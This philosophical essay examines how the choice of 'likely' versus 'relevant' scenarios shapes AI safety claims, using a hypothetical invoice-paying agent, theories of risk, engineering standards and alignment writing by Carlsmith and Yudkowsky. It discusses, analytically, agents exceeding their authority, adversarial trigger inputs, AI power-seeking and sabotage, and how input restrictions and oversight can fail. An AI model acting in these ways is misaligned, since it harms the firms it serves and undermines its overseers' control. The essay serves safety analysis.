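Lewis had also described possible worlds, complete ways that things could be, and ordered them by their similarity to the actual world. Duncan Pritchard, in *Risk* (2015), used this ordering to argue that probability is the wrong measure of risk. On his modal account, the risk of an event depends on how similar the actual world is to the closest possible world in which the event occurs. The closeness test turns this account into a rule about scenarios.

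In Pritchard's main example, a scientist has hidden a bomb in a crowded area. In one version, it explodes if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery, at odds of fourteen million to one. In the other, it explodes if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, Accrington Stanley beat Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that both versions have the same odds, but considers the lottery bomb far riskier because only a few coloured balls need to fall in a certain way, whereas much more would have to change for the other three events to happen.

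Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, doubt that the example refutes the probabilistic view. They argue that it sets the probability of the second chain of events too high. A bookmaker offered them 5,000 to 1 on a similar ten-goal upset, and three independent events at those odds have a joint probability of about 1 in 125 billion. People also find the lottery result easier to imagine, and they tend to rate easily imagined events as more probable. In a survey of 105 people, the second bomb was the most common preference, but a majority judged the two risks equal, and about one in three thought the lottery bomb riskier.

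Ebert and colleagues nevertheless offer an account of risk that fits the minority's answer. When a car fails to start and the driver says "that's not normal", she means that there must be some explanation, such as a dead battery, and not only that it seldom happens. A runaway victory by the weakest horse in a race also needs explaining, but no particular six lottery numbers do, because some six have to come up. On this normalcy account, the risk of an event given a body of evidence depends on the normalcy of the most normal world in which it occurs.

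Evidence can change the answer for a single invoice. A clerk looking at a familiar-looking invoice would want an explanation if it turned out to be forged. A fraud analyst who has seen none of the month's million invoices, and knows only that about 100 are forged, would be no more surprised to learn that this was one of them than to learn that a particular lottery number had been drawn.

A third bomb is a problem for both accounts. It explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 are drawn, at odds of about a billion to one. Those numbers could be drawn as easily as any others, and the result would need no more explanation than in the ordinary lottery. On both accounts, this bomb is therefore as risky as the first, although it is about 80 times less likely to explode. Ebert and colleagues, who devised the case, conclude that normalcy cannot provide everything people want from a notion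 of risk. They favour pluralism, the view that probability and normalcy are both legitimate notions of risk.

The invoice agent could have a flaw much like the lottery bomb. Suppose that it empties the account whenever an invoice carries one particular reference of twelve letters and digits. If references were random, the chance of meeting that one would be about 1 in 5 billion billion per invoice. An accident that unlikely isn't worth worrying about, and a measure that rates it as risky as a one-in-a-thousand accident is a poor guide. But a fraudster may find the reference by studying a copy of the agent, and then she only has to type it. Closeness is most useful as a measure of danger when somebody can choose the event, but a test based on an adversary's reach deals with such cases more directly. That test has to specify what the adversary knows about the agent, what she can send it and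 how long she will keep trying.

### When the unlikely scenario happens

No world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself, so on the modal account everything that happens was at maximum risk of happening. Ebert and colleagues object with the case of someone about to drill into a wall in a 1970s West Australian house. If the wall contains asbestos, the risk that it does is at its maximum. The risk can be low only if there is no asbestos, so she can't judge it low without first deciding whether the wall contains asbestos, which is the question that made her hesitate.

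Pritchard replied in 2022 that this confuses the actual risk with a reasonable assessment of it. The driller's estimate of the risk can be reasonable given what she knows and still be wrong. Smith (2023), in *An objection to the modal account of risk*, answers that the distinction doesn't help her. If low risk entails that the wall is free of asbestos, she can reasonably judge the risk low only when she can reasonably judge the wall free of it. She then has no reason to care about other worlds. Smith compares "drill if the risk is low" with "drill if no wall in the neighbourhood contains asbestos", which is sound advice but useless to someone who doesn't know about her own wall.

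Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts and defends the consequence. Someone who gets shot was not safe from being shot, and few people would find it strange to say so. In one of his examples, John has lived for over a month in a house with enough nuclear waste buried in the garden to kill anyone who stays that long. John is clearly at high risk of dying from radiation. It would be odd to add that there was only a low risk of nuclear waste in his garden, since the waste is what endangers him. Grossi thinks people resist the conclusion because they slip into thinking about probability or their own evidence. He too accepts more than one notion of risk.

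His examples show that people sometimes talk this way, especially when they know more than the person in danger. But as Smith complained, the examples give the driller nothing to act on.

For a safety claim, though, the closeness test has the advantage that every scenario the agent actually meets counts as relevant. The claim therefore covers everything that a likely-scenario claim covers on its actual reading, as well as the near misses. If a firm does hand over its account and the agent empties it, the company can truthfully call the scenario irrelevant on the normalcy test, because abnormal things sometimes happen, but not on the closeness test. A customer who may later want compensation has reason to prefer the closeness test.

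Like the driller, the engineer who must list the scenarios in advance doesn't know which world is actual, so she has to include whatever is close to any of the worlds her evidence leaves open. O'Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, point out that amending Pritchard's account in this way would give up something he wanted, an objective risk that doesn't depend on anyone's evidence. That seems a small loss for the purpose of writing a list.

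### Whether small risks add up

On the modal and normalcy accounts, a group of scenarios is never riskier than its riskiest member, because the closest or most normal world in which A or B happens is one in which A happens or one in which B happens. So if A and B are each low risk, "A or B" is too. Ebert and colleagues call this inference checklist reasoning. It is invalid for probabilities, but it seems to underlie some established practices. Some regulators disregard every hazard below a fixed level of risk, and criminal courts apply "beyond reasonable doubt" separately to each element of a crime, such as taking the property and intending to keep it. Ebert and colleagues count the normalcy account's fit with these practices in its favour, but grant that the practices may need reform.

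In *A unified theory of risk*, Hirvelä and Paterson (2024) see this as a defect instead, and the example of the 10,000 types of odd request supports their view. On the normalcy account, if each type would call for an explanation, then so would the arrival of at least one. A company that used normalcy to write its list could therefore leave out all 10,000, although it would probably meet one within the year if the types are independent.

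O'Sullivan and Mace try to reconcile the accounts by assigning them different uses. A healthy runner deciding whether to enter a marathon can reason that the risk of dying from cardiac arrest is low because her death would call for an explanation. A city council deciding whether to hold the race cannot reason this way. At about one death per 100,000 runners, a race with 10,000 entrants has roughly a 10% chance of a death, and the council has to decide how many defibrillators to buy. Similarly, the handover of the account would be a strange event for one firm's finance director, but the company that serves all 1,000 firms will probably see it happen.

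O'Sullivan and Mace are persuasive about the council but less so about the runner. They argue that individuals rarely have statistics for people just like themselves, which is the reference class problem again, but can easily tell whether an event would need explaining. They imagine a runner whose parent has an inherited heart condition. She has a 50% chance of having it too, and people with the condition have about a 0.05% risk of dying in the race. They say she can recognise the danger by considering normalcy, while the probability remains low. But her chance of dying is about 0.025%, some 25 times the average, so anyone who compares the two probabilities can recognise the danger too.

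Hirvelä and Paterson prefer a single measure that combines closeness with the proportion of worlds in which an event occurs. Each world gets a similarity score s, which is 1 for the actual world and lower for the others, and the risk of an event A is

R(A) = (sum of s over the worlds where A occurs) / (sum of s over all worlds).

In their illustration, the actual world has a score of 1 and four other worlds have scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 3. An event that occurs only in the actual world has a risk of 1/3. An event that occurs only in the two worlds with scores of 0.7 has a risk of 1.4/3, or about 0.47, so it is riskier even though it doesn't happen. If there are a thousand worlds and all but the actual one have a score of 0.9, an event that occurs only in the actual world has a risk of about 0.1%. Low risk therefore no longer entails that the event won't happen, and the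 driller can judge the risk low without deciding what is in her wall. The risks of mutually exclusive events add up, and the billion-to-one bomb is less risky than the fourteen-million-to-one bomb.

Claims about relevant scenarios use closeness rather than normalcy because some events need explaining even when everyone expects them. A stick of uncooked spaghetti, bent from both ends, breaks into three or more pieces. Someone who has watched this many times knows it will happen again, but it still calls for an explanation, so the normalcy account still rates the risk as low. This objection has some force for learned systems, since their developers often see regularities they cannot explain. If a batch of duplicate invoices reached the agent on the first of every month and nobody knew why, it would be absurd to leave duplicates off the list of relevant scenarios until somebody found out.

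One problem with the unified measure, as Grossi notes, is that it still gives the actual world extra weight, so when a fair die lands on 6, that result counts as having been slightly riskier than the others. In practice, it is also unclear where the scores would come from. Hirvelä and Paterson acknowledge that their risks obey the axioms of probability, and reply that closeness adds a constraint on how to assign them. They also describe an optional version that multiplies each world's value by the harm done there. An engineer who adopted this version would have something very like the weighted reading of "likely", with similarity in place of frequency. She would have to guess the scores unless she had frequencies, in which case she would hardly need the scores. She would also need a cut-off to decide which scenarios are relevant, and she could again get scenarios below it by dividing them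 into smaller types.

### A mixed test from engineering

Engineers often choose scenarios by asking both whether they can happen and whether they bear on harm. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for arguing that a learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, is safe enough for its place in a larger system. After installing the component, engineers test the system against operational scenarios. These must be ones that "may occur during the system life" and that are "meaningful with respect to the safety requirements of the system".

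Each condition is underspecified. "May occur" could mean physical possibility, closeness or a probability above some threshold, and the choice matters a great deal. "Meaningful" depends on the safety requirements, which engineers derive from an analysis of hazards. If the invoice agent must never pay money into an account that isn't the supplier's, forged invoices are plainly meaningful. The handover of a whole account is less clearly meaningful, unless somebody has also thought to require that the agent never use more authority than it needs for approved invoices. If the analysts overlook a hazard, it leads to no requirement and so adds no relevant scenarios.

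For a self-driving car, Hawkins and colleagues give changing lanes, crossing a roundabout and stopping at a red light as example scenarios. A team that followed these examples would mostly test likely scenarios. Elsewhere they pay more attention to rare ones. They observe that machine learning developers often treat requirements as implicit in the training data, which is a serious problem for rare events such as accidents. They also name adversarial behaviour as one source of the faulty inputs that a design must allow for.

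Hawkins and colleagues require more than a written limit on what a system is designed for. If engineers build a pedestrian detector for daylight only, they would have to record this assumption, monitor the light while the car is in use, and make the car hand control back to a human driver when the light falls below a set level. The safety claim therefore still covers nightfall, when the car has to notice the change and hand over in time.

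A light meter makes this easy to check, but the invoice agent has nothing comparable. If the company limits the scope to genuine invoices, the agent can only know it has left its scope by recognising a forgery, which it does badly. A developer can reasonably exclude a condition that the system, or somebody watching it, can detect in time. If nobody can detect it, customers can still learn from the exclusion who bears a loss, but the exclusion doesn't prevent the loss.

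### Choosing a flattering test

A developer who can choose any criterion for which scenarios are relevant can choose one that makes her system look safe. Using the month's record, the company could declare that only routine invoices are relevant and advertise one wrong payment in 98,000, without mentioning that the agent pays three in ten forged invoices.

The advertised figure would be true, but it would mislead anyone who took "relevant" to include forgeries. The company should at least describe the test next to the figure, though that helps only people who see the two together.

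Hawkins and colleagues also require engineers to justify their set of operational scenarios and explain how they found scenarios that represent real use. A good justification would hold whatever the test results were. "Our customers receive no invoices from outside, because all their suppliers use a closed network" meets that standard, if it is true. "Forgeries are a matter for the police" looks like a reason found after seeing the results. Choosing the test of relevance before anyone runs the agent makes such reasons harder to use, as does dividing the scenarios into types beforehand.

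Who will rely on the claim also limits the choice of relevance test. O'Sullivan and Mace argue that people have a concept of risk because it helps them make decisions that reduce harm when they are uncertain. By the same reasoning, a relevance test should be judged by how well it serves a particular decision. An insurer that covers all 1,000 firms needs to know about every scenario that could lead to a large payout, including those that would be unusual for any one firm. A bank deciding whether to let the agent issue payment orders should ask what a fraudster could make the agent do. An administrator setting the agent's permissions at one firm needs to know how it behaves with authority over the whole account. The company may therefore have to make different claims to them, and it should not choose the tests alone.

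Critics can misuse the same freedom. Someone who insists on including every physically possible scenario can call any agent unsafe and will usually be right, but that doesn't help a customer choose between two agents if both fail. The hard disagreements are between these extremes. Whether one careless click makes a scenario "close" is a matter of judgement, and a developer with several defensible tests will be tempted to choose the most favourable one. She can remove much of this temptation by reporting the results under each test. For the invoice agent, such a report would have no figure for the handover of an account, and the administrator should know this before she chooses a setting.

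## How the choice changes what the claim means

The administrator could receive two correct reports on the same agent, one calling it safe and the other calling it unsafe. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems aim at what their designers intend, have found the same split and named its two extremes.

### Full and practical alignment

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher now at the AI company Anthropic, defined the two terms in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Both concern misaligned behaviour, meaning unintended behaviour caused by a fault in what the system aims at. A system that fails to make money on the stock market because it misjudges a price isn't misaligned. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

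A fully aligned system shows no misaligned behaviour on any input that the basic physical conditions of our universe allow. That includes absurd coincidences, such as a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hitting the same bridge in the same millisecond. Inputs here are information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, so full alignment doesn't require good behaviour after somebody has edited the system's weights. A practically aligned system only has to avoid misaligned behaviour on the inputs it will actually receive.

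Full alignment counts every physically possible scenario as relevant, while practical alignment is a likely-scenario claim on the actual reading. Carlsmith notes that practical alignment holds relative to a set of inputs. A system can therefore lose it by moving to another job, even if nothing inside the system changes.

Full alignment covers many scenarios but only one kind of failure. A fully aligned invoice agent could still pay forged invoices, because a forger can deceive an agent that aims to pay the right supplier. A finance director who hears "fully aligned" would therefore be wrong to conclude that her money is safe. A system can also be fully aligned without sharing its designers' values, for example if it shuts down or asks a person whenever it receives an input the designers didn't plan for.

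Carlsmith says that practical alignment is what we ultimately care about. He doesn't argue this at length, but bad behaviour on an input that a system never receives harms nobody. His argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity is also about inputs that systems do receive. One premise is that it will be much harder to build advanced systems that avoid unintended power-seeking on every input they would receive in use than to build systems that fail at this but still look attractive to deploy. The next is that some deployed systems will receive inputs on which they seek power and collectively do more than a trillion dollars of damage.

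He still calls a lack of full alignment "a red flag" when the system would harm its makers or seize power over them in some physically possible circumstances. The makers' safety then depends on preventing those circumstances. A fully aligned system is practically aligned whatever inputs it receives, so nobody has to predict or control them.

How serious the warning is depends on how likely the scenario is. An invoice agent that would empty any account it controlled is alarming if one wrong click can give it control. If it would do so only during an asteroid impact, the direct danger is negligible, though its developers should want to know whether the same fault could appear in ordinary conditions.

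### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposes a stricter standard, under which an AI's code should not lead to disaster even if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. He counts such a failure as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain that power. The AI passes if it remains aligned, avoids catastrophe or fails safely, for example by pausing to ask its user.

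Yudkowsky imagines NASA discovering that a certain alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines. The engineers would fix the program even though no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because a failure in one odd case shows that the program handles some more general case wrongly.

Yudkowsky also objects to designs whose safety depends on a guess about what the AI can't do. A programmer who relies on a pause button, for example, is guessing that the AI won't gain new abilities faster than she can react. As a first line of defence, he would have the AI detect any new ability and stop until somebody approves its use. For the second, he would assume that the first has failed and add barriers suited to an AI with realistic powers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

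Carlsmith defines full alignment by how the actual system, with its actual abilities, responds to physically possible inputs, not by how an all-powerful version of it would behave. He doubts that there is usually any fact about what an all-powerful version of a given agent would do, since there is no single "omnipotent Coca-Cola company" or omnipotent version of his mother's dog. If some of those inputs make the system more capable and it then misbehaves, it is not fully aligned. If its designers make it more capable by other means, he treats the result as a separate problem, which depends on the process they use.

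This is a good objection to the test as a definition, but a weaker one to the test as a design rule. Nobody can say what an omnipotent invoice agent would do with its power, but whether the agent stops when it finds that it has authority nobody has confirmed is a clear question, and engineers can investigate it with a dummy account. An agent that reliably stops never uses the power, so they don't need to describe what it would do with it.

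The rocket example transfers poorly to learned systems for another reason. A programmer can often find the faulty lines and fix them easily, but a learned system's failure on a strange input may come from the same weights that produce good behaviour elsewhere. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), points out that slightly altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool an image classifier, and that the classifier may still be reliable enough for real use. A developer who had to remove every such failure before release might never release anything. That requirement may be right for a system that could end civilisation, but it would be excessive for one that sorts holiday photographs.

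### Dangerous inputs

Carlsmith has since restated his aim in a series of essays. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) defines an input as dangerous if it gives an AI a real chance of succeeding at rogue behaviour, meaning seeking power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. The AI only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. Carlsmith later adds that safety in this sense is relative to an environment and a level of capability.

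In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith applies the same idea to concepts. Yudkowsky argued that even an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would end up making borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and we didn't. Carlsmith replies that a concept such as honesty has to withstand only as much pressure as the AI in question will actually put on it. Two people can disagree about what counts as honest in far-fetched cases and still both be honest in the cases that come up.

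The restated aim combines the two kinds of claim. "Dangerous" limits the relevant scenarios by severity, and "will in fact meet" restricts "likely" scenarios to those that actually occur. The aim covers fewer scenarios than practical alignment does, because strange behaviour on a harmless input no longer matters. For the invoice agent, it might cover only the months in which a firm actually hands over its account.

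Evidence about this small set is unusually hard to get, because a developer can't try the AI on a truly dangerous input without running the risk she wants to rule out. Carlsmith calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He doesn't think it is hopeless, and gives two examples: he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, though the friend has never had a good opportunity, and the moon landing succeeded at the first attempt that mattered. But as an AI becomes more capable, it has a dangerous option in more situations, so developers can safely test it in fewer. Some harmless situations can't be tested either, since no developer can yet show an AI a world in which somebody has cured cancer.

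### Four invoice agents

The likely-scenario claim about the invoice agent is that it will make fewer than 1 wrong payment per 10,000 invoices on the mix of invoices that the current 1,000 firms will send next month. The relevant-scenario claim is that the agent will pay fewer than 1 in 1,000 forged invoices from any outsider who can send it invoices but can't alter the list of suppliers, and that it will never use more authority than it needs to pay approved invoices, however much it has.

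The agent from the month's record, here called the trusting agent, satisfies the likely-scenario claim, with 1 wrong payment in 12,500, but fails the other claim because it pays 3 in 10 forgeries. A wary agent satisfies the other claim but fails the likely-scenario claim. It telephones the supplier before it pays into a new account and stops work if it finds that it has too much authority, but it pays 1 in 20 irregular invoices twice, which makes 1,000 wrong payments a month, ten times the limit. A sound agent satisfies both claims, and a poor agent fails both.

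| Agent | Next month, same firms | New customer | Wider permissions | Hostile user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | under 100 wrong payments, if the mix holds | limit on forgeries still applies, overall rate depends on the new mix | leaves extra authority unused | resists the outsider described |
| Trusting | about 80 wrong payments, if the mix holds | overall rate depends on the new mix | no conclusion | pays about 3 in 10 ordinary forgeries |
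| Wary | about 1,000 wrong payments, mostly duplicates | limit on forgeries still applies, duplicates vary with irregular invoices | leaves extra authority unused | resists forgers, but a dishonest supplier may profit |
| Poor | over 1,000 wrong payments, some to forgers | no general assurance | no conclusion | pays forgeries and duplicates |

If 5% of a new customer's invoices are forged, the trusting agent will wrongly pay about 1.5% of all its invoices, 150 times the limit. The relevant-scenario claim carries over better because it sets a separate limit for forgeries that applies however many a firm receives.

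The difference is clearest with hostile users. A fraudster who sends the trusting agent ten ordinary forgeries has a 97% chance of at least one payment, if the attempts are independent, and she can do better by studying which ones succeed. The wary agent would probably stop her. But a genuine supplier could get paid twice by leaving order numbers off his invoices, and the relevant-scenario claim doesn't cover this case because whoever wrote it was thinking of forgers.

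Even the sound agent offers only limited assurance if the company widens its permissions. The company may infer that the agent won't use authority it doesn't need. But if the company wants the agent to use its new permissions, perhaps to negotiate discounts, neither claim covers how well or how honestly it will negotiate.

The poor agent may still suit a firm that receives only routine invoices over a closed network, because the firm would never trigger either of the agent's faults.

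### Restricting the inputs or changing the system

The company could make the trusting agent safe in likely scenarios for the high-fraud firm without changing the agent, by accepting invoices only through a network closed to outsiders. The agent would still pay 3 in 10 of any forgeries that got through, so the relevant-scenario claim would remain false. To make that claim true, the company has to change the agent, for example by training it to telephone suppliers as the wary agent does.

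Carlsmith divides the task of preventing misaligned power-seeking in the same way. Designers make the system behave safely on some set of inputs, X, and then they and others keep its inputs within X. The larger X is, the less they rely on restricting inputs, and a system that is safe on every possible input needs no restriction.

People rely on such restrictions all the time. Carlsmith gives the example of hiring a contractor, Bob, who cares about his own money but not about Carlsmith's. Carlsmith pays Bob for the work and doesn't let him near the company's bank account. This works even though their aims differ. But if Bob is a better hacker than Carlsmith realises, the restriction fails, perhaps without anyone noticing. A permissions menu likewise restricts an agent only while the agent can't change the settings or persuade someone else to.

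Restrictions also need maintenance. A customer who starts to accept invoices by email exposes the agent to forged invoices again, perhaps without knowing that the safety claim depended on the closed network. A change to the agent itself is present in every copy, wherever it is used, though later retraining may undo it.

The contrast is weaker under some tests of relevance. If only close scenarios count as relevant, a bank can make the handover of an account irrelevant by requiring a second signature, even though the agent stays the same. The contrast also depends on whether "the agent" includes the rule that holds large payments for approval.

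### From "safe" to more access

Confusion between the two kinds of claim does most damage when somebody uses one to justify giving a system more access. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Tests show that the agent is safe in the scenarios it is likely to meet.
2. So the agent is safe.
3. A safe agent may have more access.
4. So this agent may have more access.

The argument omits the fact that giving agents more access changes which scenarios are likely. At present, a firm gives the agent authority over its whole account by mistake in about 1 of every 10,000 firm-months. If the company gives every agent that authority on purpose, the scenario will occur at every firm every month. The tests in step 1 covered only the scenarios that are likely with current access.

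For the argument to work, "safe" has to mean the same thing in steps 2 and 3. If it means "safe in the scenarios likely with its present access", step 2 follows from step 1, but step 3 is false. If it means "safe with the access it is about to get", step 3 is reasonable, but step 2 doesn't follow.

A defender could point out that employers reason this way about people, and are often right to. An employer may give the company chequebook to a clerk who has handled petty cash honestly for years. She is assuming that honesty with small sums is a good sign of honesty with large ones, and she can support this from long experience of other clerks. A company with a new kind of agent needs its own evidence for that assumption.

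The company could do so by widening access in stages, for example by raising the agent's payment limit from $1,000 to $10,000 and testing the agent there before going further. Each stage supplies evidence about scenarios that the previous one made likely, and the company can accept a failure and learn from it as long as it can recover. The method stops working at the first stage where a failure would be irreversible, which is where the inputs become dangerous in Carlsmith's sense. Access can make a failure worse as well as more likely. Carlsmith observes that an AI can sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if it already does most of the security work.

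Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse, by arguing that a system is unsafe because it fails in some possible scenario, and that it will therefore cause a disaster. Carlsmith finds a gap of this sort in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives. Carlsmith thinks this quite plausible, but replies that it implies odd behaviour on some hypothetical inputs, which is very different from catastrophic power-seeking on the inputs an AI actually receives.

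Yudkowsky and Soares reply that today's AIs may only occasionally encounter situations radically unlike their training, whereas a superintelligent AI would encounter them constantly because its intelligence would give it more options. If they are right, greater ability changes which scenarios are likely in the same way that greater access does, and the gap closes. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but not that it must. Developers might increase an AI's abilities only while it has no rogue options, test it thoroughly at the new level, and then continue to train it on the tasks it performs. The disagreement is therefore more about how quickly an AI would encounter strange failures than about whether such failures exist.

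### Whether expected harm makes the choice unnecessary

A risk manager may see no need to choose between likely and relevant scenarios. She can include them all, multiply the probability of each by the harm it would do, and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ.

This is the weighted reading of "likely" with a cost attached to each failure. She can use it to compare two agents or to decide whether a safeguard is worth its price. If she has good figures for every term, it is hard to find a better way to decide how much money to set aside.

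Often she doesn't have them. Suppose the 80 wrong payments a month cost $1,000 each, or $80,000 in total. A faulty software update might also give the agent authority over every customer's account and cause a $100 million loss. If the chance of such an update is one in a million each month, it adds $100 to the expected monthly loss. If the chance is one in a thousand, it adds $100,000, more than all the ordinary mistakes together. The company has never had such an update, but even 3,000 months (250 years) without one would show only that the monthly chance is probably below one in a thousand.

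The risk manager can always write down her best guess. Carlsmith did this for the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put it at about 5% in the report he made public in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He called the original figure "highly-unstable". Others can see from such a guess what he believes and dispute it premise by premise. But for a harm this large, the guess largely determines any total that includes it, so the total is no more stable than the guess.

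Her better reply is that anyone who leaves a scenario off a list of relevant ones has also judged its probability and harm, even if they refuse to estimate the probability, because they have treated the product of the two as small enough to ignore.

The judgement may need only a bound on the probability, though. Carlsmith says that a bridge doesn't need to withstand a nuclear attack, but a store for an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone should, because nuclear attacks "just aren't sufficiently unlikely". We can accept this without knowing how probable a nuclear attack is. Similarly, if the company will tolerate an expected loss of $1,000 a month from faulty updates, a loss of $100 million is acceptable only if its monthly chance is below 1 in 100,000. The company can't establish that from its record, so the scenario belongs on the list. Capping payments to limit the loss to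 $1 million would raise the acceptable monthly chance to 1 in 1,000.

Used this way, expected harm provides a test of relevance. A scenario counts unless there is good evidence that its probability is below a limit, and the limit falls as the harm rises, as in Lewis's rule about stakes. Each probability in the sum still depends on the period it covers. For example, a chance of 1 in 1,000 each month comes to about 11% over ten years.

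## How long a period "likely" should cover

The chance of meeting a scenario grows with use, and a short formula shows how fast. Let λ be the rate at which the scenario arises per unit of exposure, and let E be the exposure. Divide E into n equal slices, each so small that the scenario can arise in it at most once. The chance of meeting the scenario in any one slice is about λE/n. If the slices are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without meeting it is (1 − λE/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λE) as n grows. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

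P = 1 − exp(−λE).

When λE is small, P is nearly equal to λE, so doubling the exposure roughly doubles P. P reaches 63% when λE is 1 and 95% when λE is 3.

Suppose the company that makes the invoice agent adds a confirmation screen to its permissions menu. The chance that any given firm mistakenly gives the agent authority over its whole account then falls from 1 in 10,000 per month to 1 in 10,000 per year.

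| Firms | Period | Exposure in firm-years | Chance of at least one mistaken grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 years | 5,000 | 39% |
| 1 | about 513 years | 513 | 5% |
| 1,000 | about 6 months | 513 | 5% |

If "likely" means a chance above 5%, the mistake becomes likely after about 513 years for one firm, six months for 1,000 firms and 19 days for 10,000 firms. The total exposure is about 513 firm-years in each case, so "likely within a year" is incomplete without the number of firms. Rare behaviour in a model that answers millions of queries adds up in the same way.

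The right unit of exposure depends on the cause. Slips in a menu happen separately at each firm, so the company should count firm-years. If the main danger is a faulty software update that reaches every firm at once, the company should count updates, because new customers make the accident bigger but no more likely.

The formula also requires a known rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, warn that a safety assessment made before a system enters service may be badly wrong, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Strigini (2025) gave a numerical example in a workshop talk. Suppose that 90% of new airliner types have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger who knows nothing more about a new type faces a risk of up to about 1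 in 1,000 per flight.

That average gives the right risk for one flight, but for many flights we have to work out the chance of an accident separately for each possible rate and then average the results. Over 10,000 flights, a good type has only about a 0.1% chance of an accident and a bad type is almost sure to have one, so the overall chance is about 10%. Putting the average rate into the formula would make an accident look almost certain. Flights without an accident also lower the average quickly, because a bad type would probably have crashed early. After 1,000 such flights, the risk on the next one falls to about 1.5 in 10 million.

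### Candidate horizons

With 1,000 firms and a threshold of 5%, the choice of horizon decides whether the mistaken grant counts as a likely scenario:

| Horizon | Length in this example | Chance | Likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test period | 1 month | 0.8% | no |
| Time to the next review | 6 months | 4.9% | no |
| Service life | 5 years | 39% | yes |
| Time within which harm can be undone | 3 days, while the bank can recall a payment | 0.08% | no |
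| No limit | | approaches 100% | yes |

The test period has the advantage that engineers have direct evidence about it, but customers use the agent after the test, and a short test misses rare events. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses a RAND Corporation calculation about autonomous cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Cars with the same fatality rate would have a 95% chance of at least one fatality in 275 million miles, so autonomous cars would have to drive that far without one to show with 95% confidence that they are safer than those drivers. By the time of the paper, Waymo's autonomous cars had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads. Cars as dangerous as the average human driver would drive 20 million miles without a fatality about 80% of the time.

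Under American airworthiness rules, the length of a test can still limit how long an airplane may be used. Until a full-scale fatigue test of an airplane's structure is finished, no airplane of that type may fly more than half as many cycles as the test structure has completed. The test therefore serves as evidence about future use, but only within the number of cycles already tested, with a margin.

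The time until the next review is a suitable period for "likely" to cover if the company can act on what the review finds. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives a numerical example in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that airplane systems are safe. A backup part can fail without anyone noticing until a mechanic checks it. If it fails at a rate of 4 in a million per hour and the mechanic checks it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has failed by the check is about 4 in 1,000, which exceeds the example's limit of 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would reduce that chance to the limit.

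If a company reviews its invoice agent every month instead of every six months, the chance of a mistaken grant per period falls from 4.9% to 0.8%, but firms still make just as many mistaken grants in a year. The review reduces the danger only if somebody finds these grants and cancels them before the agent does harm. Otherwise, the shorter period just makes the safety claim easier to satisfy.

Engineers often choose the service life, which covers all the harm that the agent can do. The AMLAS guidance, for example, refers to scenarios that may occur during the "system life". But a learned system's life is hard to define. The National Academies argue that when a system operates in an open world, engineers must continually detect new kinds of situation, collect data on them and retrain the system. The trained network may then last only a few months, while the product built around it lasts for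 years. A forecast for the whole product has to cover versions of the network that nobody has trained yet.

Makers of aircraft structures can state the period and extend it later. *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), a US rule meant to prevent catastrophic failures from widespread metal fatigue, led to a "limit of validity" for airplanes, the number of flight cycles or flight hours within which the evidence shows that such fatigue will not occur. To extend the limit under *14 CFR Ch. I (1–1–24 Edition)* (2024), an applicant needs test evidence and analysis and, where available, service experience or results from taking apart heavily used airplanes of similar design. Cycles and hours measure exposure, so an airplane that flies twice as often reaches its limit in half the time.

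The time available for undoing harm is a better guide to how low the threshold should be than to how long the horizon should be, since people can accept a higher chance of a mistake that they can reverse. If the horizon extended only as far as harm could be undone, it would be shortest for the worst failures. If the bank can recall payments for three days, the company can correct any mistake it notices in that time, so the horizon for payments would be three days. Nobody can take back leaked account numbers, so the horizon for a leak would be zero, and no scenario is likely over a period of zero length.

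### The period of reliance

Another proposal is to match the horizon to the period for which people rely on the claim. A finance director who signs a two-year contract needs a claim that covers two years, and an insurer who sets next year's premium needs one that covers that year. An administrator who chooses a permission setting and never looks at it again may need one that covers five years or more. As with tests of relevance, the right horizon depends on who relies on the claim and what they must decide.

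The horizon should include the time a firm needs to stop using the agent. The company might try to shorten the period by writing "valid for 30 days" in the contract, but a firm that can't realistically stop after 30 days will rely on the agent for longer. A firm that has dismissed its payment clerks may need four months to hire and train new ones, so even if it decides each month whether to keep the agent, each decision commits it for five months. The horizon also has to cover people who never made that decision, such as a supplier whose bank details the agent stores, who is exposed for as long as those details are worth stealing.

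People may also keep relying on a claim out of habit after it expires. An expiry date helps only if somebody checks it, and a customer who bought the agent because of a one-year claim may not notice when the year ends. It is usually easier for the company to remind her than for her to keep track of the date herself.

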